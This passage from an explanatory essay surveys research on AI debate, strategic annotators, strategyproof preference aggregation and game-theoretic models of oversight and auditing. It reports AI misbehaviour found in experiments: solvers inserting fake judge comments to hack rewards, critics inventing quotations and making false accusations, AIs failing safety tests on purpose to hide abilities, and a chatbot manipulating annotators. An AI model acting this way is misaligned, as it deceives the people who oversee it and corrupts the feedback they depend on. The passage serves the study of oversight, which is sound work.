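Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would probably use a language model as the judge for most debates. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same debates, with mixed results:

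| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models already had the relevant facts, so a debate could add little and could lead them away from correct answers. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. Taken together, these judges started at about the same accuracy as the human participants, but debate still didn't help consistently. For example, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. These instructions may imitate a mistaken person poorly, because a model might keep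 its assigned belief only because it is following the instructions.

The earlier *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern. Debate gave weaker AI judges little or no advantage over answering directly, except on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. But when the AI system could choose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to accept its choice if an opponent argued against it, so training on their verdicts would reinforce fewer of the system's mistakes.

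The judge also has to be good enough to follow the argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A strong enough debater might still make arguments that a given judge can't follow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by the same researchers, cites a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four games as the stronger system improved.

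Panels of AI judges don't automatically correct for shared errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. When the copies discussed their verdicts, those in the minority switched sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. This fits Voudouris and others' argument for diverse juries, though the experiment can't show whether the different models or the personas caused the improvement.

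### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The experiments discussed so far tested debaters without training them, but the 2018 proposal was about what systems learn from winning and losing. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to debate and found that judges became more accurate. But their debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the training couldn't affect which answers they chose.

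In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems while another copy of the model criticised its solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training.

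They compared this with training in which the judge saw the solution without any criticism, and with training in which a program checked each answer against the correct one:

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The last column matters more than the two-point improvement because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

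Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It began inserting comments into its solutions, written to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

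Persuasion also seems to be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge transferred to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each mathematics problem needs its own solution. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a system's behaviour on many others.

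The critic also had an incentive to fool the judge, and in early experiments it did. Its criticisms got longer and longer, and it soon won nearly every debate because their length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. They think that players trained with debate will normally exploit the judge unless designers restrict them in some such way. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

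By the end of training, the critic's instructions made little difference. One version told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but its reward was still higher when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over the wording of the problems just as a critic told to attack did. Training could also override instructions to the designers' benefit. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually stopped doing so because correct answers were easier to defend.

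Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to 50 words, and the critic's behaviour got worse. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to the level achieved with the stronger judge. But the solver also used dishonest tactics in its replies, which included capital letters and accusations against the critic. Both sides kept using such tricks, which partly cancelled out, as in the earlier example with two equally matched debaters.

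Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a 2026 experiment by Wells and others, which used a similar setup with smaller models and easier problems. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and the verdicts got worse. A solver can improve under a worsening judge as long as correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones. Suppose the critic's attacks lead the judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. A correct solution is still three times as likely to win, so the solver keeps learning. But most correct solutions lose, and anyone who relied on the verdicts to decide which answers to trust would be badly misled.

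Developers who use debate only to train a better solver can tolerate an unfair critic as long as correct solutions do better than incorrect ones. But if a person has to act on the outcome of a debate, the critic has to be reliable, and its only incentive to be reliable is the chance that a false criticism will fail.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to be helpful when rewarded for it. They fixed the solver and rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, but the critic improved slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do this reasonably well, so it could recognise correct solutions but struggled to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too random to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

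Both of the 2026 training experiments used a language model as the judge and mathematics as the subject, where a wrong step is wrong no matter who judges it. Human judges have different weaknesses from language models, and on questions of value a critic may have no comparable error to point to. Debate that works in mathematics could still fail on those questions, because it would be much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

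## Overseers and annotators with interests of their own

The judge in a debate has no stake in who wins, and the human in an assistance game shares the AI's reward. Real people may have other interests. An annotator may want a shared chatbot to suit her own tastes more than other people's, and an overseer may not want to spend time checking the AI's work. A model that allows for this has to treat people as players who may disagree with the AI or with each other and may not report honestly.

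### Exaggerating to move the average

Suppose three annotators say how cautious a chatbot's medical advice should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideals are 4, 5 and 6, and each wants the final setting as close as possible to her own.

| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 (all honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 9 (the third exaggerates) | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 5, 10 (the first and third exaggerate) | 5 | 5 |

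With averaging, the third annotator gets exactly what she wants by reporting 9. The first can respond by exaggerating in the other direction, until the two of them report 0 and 10. The setting is then back at 5, but their reports make people who nearly agree look deeply divided. With the median, the third annotator can't gain by misreporting, because any report above 5 leaves the setting at 5 and a lower one can only move it further from her ideal.

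The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that each person does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. It also doesn't reflect how far apart people are. If the third annotator's ideal really were 9, the median would still be 5. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that medians can also be inconsistent when questions are connected. Suppose three doctors each give 80% to a different one of three possible diagnoses and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every diagnosis is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30% even if one of the diagnoses must be right.

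According to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), Moulin showed in 1980 that a rule for choosing a setting on a single scale must be a median, possibly with some fixed extra votes added, if it uses only people's reported ideals, treats everyone alike, is strategyproof, and never picks a setting when another would suit some people better and nobody worse.

### One strategic rater

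In RLHF, annotators compare answers instead of naming a setting, but they can still exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that she can label answers as if her weights were different. The numbers below come from the paper's example, with brevity and sources as the two features. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about sources.

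| | Brevity | Sources | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If both annotators are honest, a system that maximises their total reward picks A. But suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity. A then seems worth nothing to her, so the totals appear to be 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The system picks B, and the second annotator gets no reward.

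Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the outcome of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating her view on a feature that no one cares about.

With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns the method into a voting rule and applies a classic theorem that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options. For example, suppose one of ten annotators decides. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while another answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. The method then picks her favourite, and the average reward is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

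Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by assuming that the designer can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

With perfect estimates, the majority of annotators determines the direction of each feature, so no annotator gains by exaggerating. With real data, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes. If all k annotators are honest, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and how well the data cover the options. Doubling the number of annotators therefore takes four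 times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

The assumption about features is strong, and it already fails for answers A and B, where the only way to get more sources is to give up brevity.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that settle each question by a vote. A vote counts which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so she cannot exaggerate the strength of her preference. They prove that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind as annotators become perfectly consistent. This requires the deployed model to face the same mix of questions as the annotators, and to choose between answers at random, much as a randomly picked annotator would. The result is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' example because that example requires a system that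 measures how strongly each annotator feels.

Ignoring strength of feeling can also do harm. If nine people each gain 0.1 from an answer and a tenth loses 10, the answer wins the vote nine to one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit when a randomly chosen person decides, but the loss was limited on four real datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

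A designer could also settle for limiting how much people can gain by lying. Under the method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a group making up a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2. This limit is loose, since it allows a group of 20% to reach 60%.

Honesty is easier to encourage when reports can later be checked against the truth. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to have more influence on a combined forecast. In their model, drivers report on traffic, and the platform later checks the reports against road sensors and gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. They prove that this keeps drivers honest and that the platform's total shortfall over T rounds grows only as √T. If the platform instead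 takes the median report, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, because the platform never learns which drivers are most accurate. However, a platform can't check reports about people's tastes this way.

Lying can also require people to give up something they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang, 2020) considers a robot that watches several people work and then helps them all. If people get enough of their reward from their own work, they do best by working towards what they really want. Someone who needs staples won't spend all day making paperclips to influence the robot. Annotators who rate a chatbot's answers don't have this reason to be honest, because they lose almost nothing by giving a false rating.

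### Acting, asking and overseeing

An overseer may want fewer interruptions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI with a fixed, already trained policy that proposes an action at each step. The AI chooses whether to take that action or ask the human, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it.

| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
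| AI asks | The proposal goes ahead | She can replace it or shut the AI down |

The overseer can't stop an AI that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an AI ask voluntarily.

The two players can have different payoffs, but the main result assumes a Markov potential game. Such a game has a single shared score, which changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only that player changes policy. Each player's payoff is therefore the score plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy. When both players learn by improving their own payoffs, they raise the same score and end up close to an equilibrium.

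Suppose the AI stops asking in one situation and gains 3. The score also rises by 3, and so does the human's payoff, apart from any change in the private part of her payoff. If being asked was worth 5 to her for its own sake, she loses 2 overall. Overman and Bayati therefore add a second condition, the ask-burden assumption, that the private part of her payoff never falls when the AI switches from asking to acting. They prove that under both conditions, an AI that gains by switching can't leave her worse off.

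They tested a version with a shared reward in a gridworld. They trained a policy to reach a goal along dirt paths, then froze it and put lava across the paths in three places. The agent following the frozen policy walked through all three. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so when she stepped in, she replaced the proposed move with a random safe one.

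The two players learned separately. The rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the AI still reached the goal. Asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28.2%. Violations also fell to zero when the players had different costs for asking and overseeing.

This shows that two learners with nearly the same goal can learn when to check. In the first experiment, the human was a program that learned alongside the AI. In the second, which used tool-using assistants, a language model played the human. Neither experiment shows whether a busy person would check when the AI asks.

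The theorem's conditions are also very strong. In a potential game, when only the AI changes its policy,

change in her payoff = change in the AI's payoff + change in her private part

so the ask-burden assumption amounts to saying that she gains at least as much as the AI whenever it stops asking. The conclusion follows at once. The worrying case, in which the AI gains by avoiding a check and she loses, is one that the assumption excludes.

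The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward, as in the gridworld, but then they no longer have separate interests. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which the human can intervene only by shutting the AI down. This version requires every proposed action to be worth at least as much to her as to the AI. An action worth 5 to the AI and −3 to her breaks this condition, but she would want the AI to ask about that kind of action.

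Small differences in reward can also add up. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and the discount factor is γ, the guarantee allows the human to lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by switching. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 40, almost as much as the penalty for entering lava.

The theorem also takes the human's policy as given. The operator in Tong's warehouse would have approved the dangerous grab if the robot had asked, so the robot made her no worse off by not asking, even though the load fell.

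If the overseer's interests conflict with the AI's, there may be no shared score at all. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI that can gain by misbehaving and an auditor for whom checking is costly. Suppose misbehaving gains the AI 2 and getting caught costs it 10, while each check costs the auditor 1 and each catch earns 10. If the auditor always checks, the AI behaves. But then checking is a waste, so the auditor stops, and the AI misbehaves again. By their formulas, both players choose at random in the only equilibrium:

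| | Auditor checks | AI misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 20% | 10% |
| Penalty for getting caught is 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch is 20 | 20% | 5% |

A heavier penalty for misbehaviour only makes the auditor check less, so to reduce misbehaviour the designer has to change the auditor's incentives. The game has no equilibrium in which no one chooses at random. Because every potential game has such an equilibrium, this can't be a potential game, and Overman and Bayati's guarantee doesn't apply.

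Agarwal and colleagues' auditor is another AI system, but a paid human reviewer could face the same payoffs. The researchers adjust both players' rewards during training because learners may never converge to the equilibrium. This reduced hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52%.

### The human as designer of the rules

The human can also set the rules before the AI makes any choices. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a designer who doesn't know what an AI wants, what it can do or what it knows. She commits to rewards or permissions that depend on what the AI reveals about itself, for example in safety tests, and on what it then does. The AI can lie about itself, but it can only understate its abilities, because it can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is too hard for it.

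Their general result is a version of the revelation principle from economics. Suppose some set of rules, with one message from the AI and one reply, leads to a certain outcome. The designer can then get the same outcome by asking the AI directly about its goals and abilities, recommending a plan that such an AI could carry out, and setting rewards that make it best for the AI to answer honestly and follow the plan. The rewards have to secure honesty and compliance together, because otherwise an AI might pretend to be weak and then ignore the plan for weak systems.

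Bergemann and colleagues also work out which plans rewards can support. Suppose an AI may be aligned or misaligned, with the same abilities either way, and the designer wants to give wide permissions only to an aligned one. Wide permissions are worth 3 to an aligned AI and 8 to a misaligned one. To get a misaligned AI to admit what it is, she has to offer a reward of at least 8. But an aligned AI would then claim to be misaligned too, because it would give up permissions worth only 3 to it, so no reward works. If the two values were reversed, any reward between 3 and 8 would work.

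The problem is easier if the possible AIs differ only in ability. The designer can reward a strong AI for showing its strength, and a weak one can't earn that reward.

All this assumes that the AI values the rewards enough to outweigh its other aims, and that the designer keeps her word. The second assumption may be hard to satisfy. A company that promised to reward any model for revealing a dangerous ability might then prefer to shut the model down.

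### When people corrupt their own feedback

These models differ in what they need to know about people:

| Model | What the human chooses | What the designer must know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Median of reports | What to report | Each person has one ideal setting and prefers settings closer to it |
| Oversight Game | Whether to trust or oversee | How much she gains or loses, compared with the AI, when it stops asking |
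| Mechanism design | The rules | What she values, how likely she thinks each type of AI is, and that she will keep to the rules |

Taking the median requires the weakest assumptions, since it works without any prediction of what people will report, as long as they have a definite ideal. Even a definite ideal may be too much to assume. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often don't express any real preference, in which case they have no preference to report honestly.

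Feedback corruption also needs different remedies when it starts with the human. The customer who gave five stars before her refund failed would have given a more accurate rating if she had known more. An annotator who reports 9 when she wants 6 already knows what she wants, so more information won't help. Decoupled approval won't help either, because she can exaggerate just as easily about an action the AI only proposed. The designer can't detect the lie from her report, because someone whose ideal is 9 would honestly report the same number. Changing the rule that combines the reports can help, as can making lying leave her worse off.

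But a rule that guards against dishonest people may still be vulnerable to a manipulative AI. Although the median stops one annotator from gaining by exaggeration, an AI that can sway most of the annotators can move the median further than the average. Suppose the chatbot persuades the second and third annotators that more caution would be better, and both now honestly report 8. The reports are then 4, 8 and 8, so the average rises from 5 to 6.7 and the median from 5 to 8.
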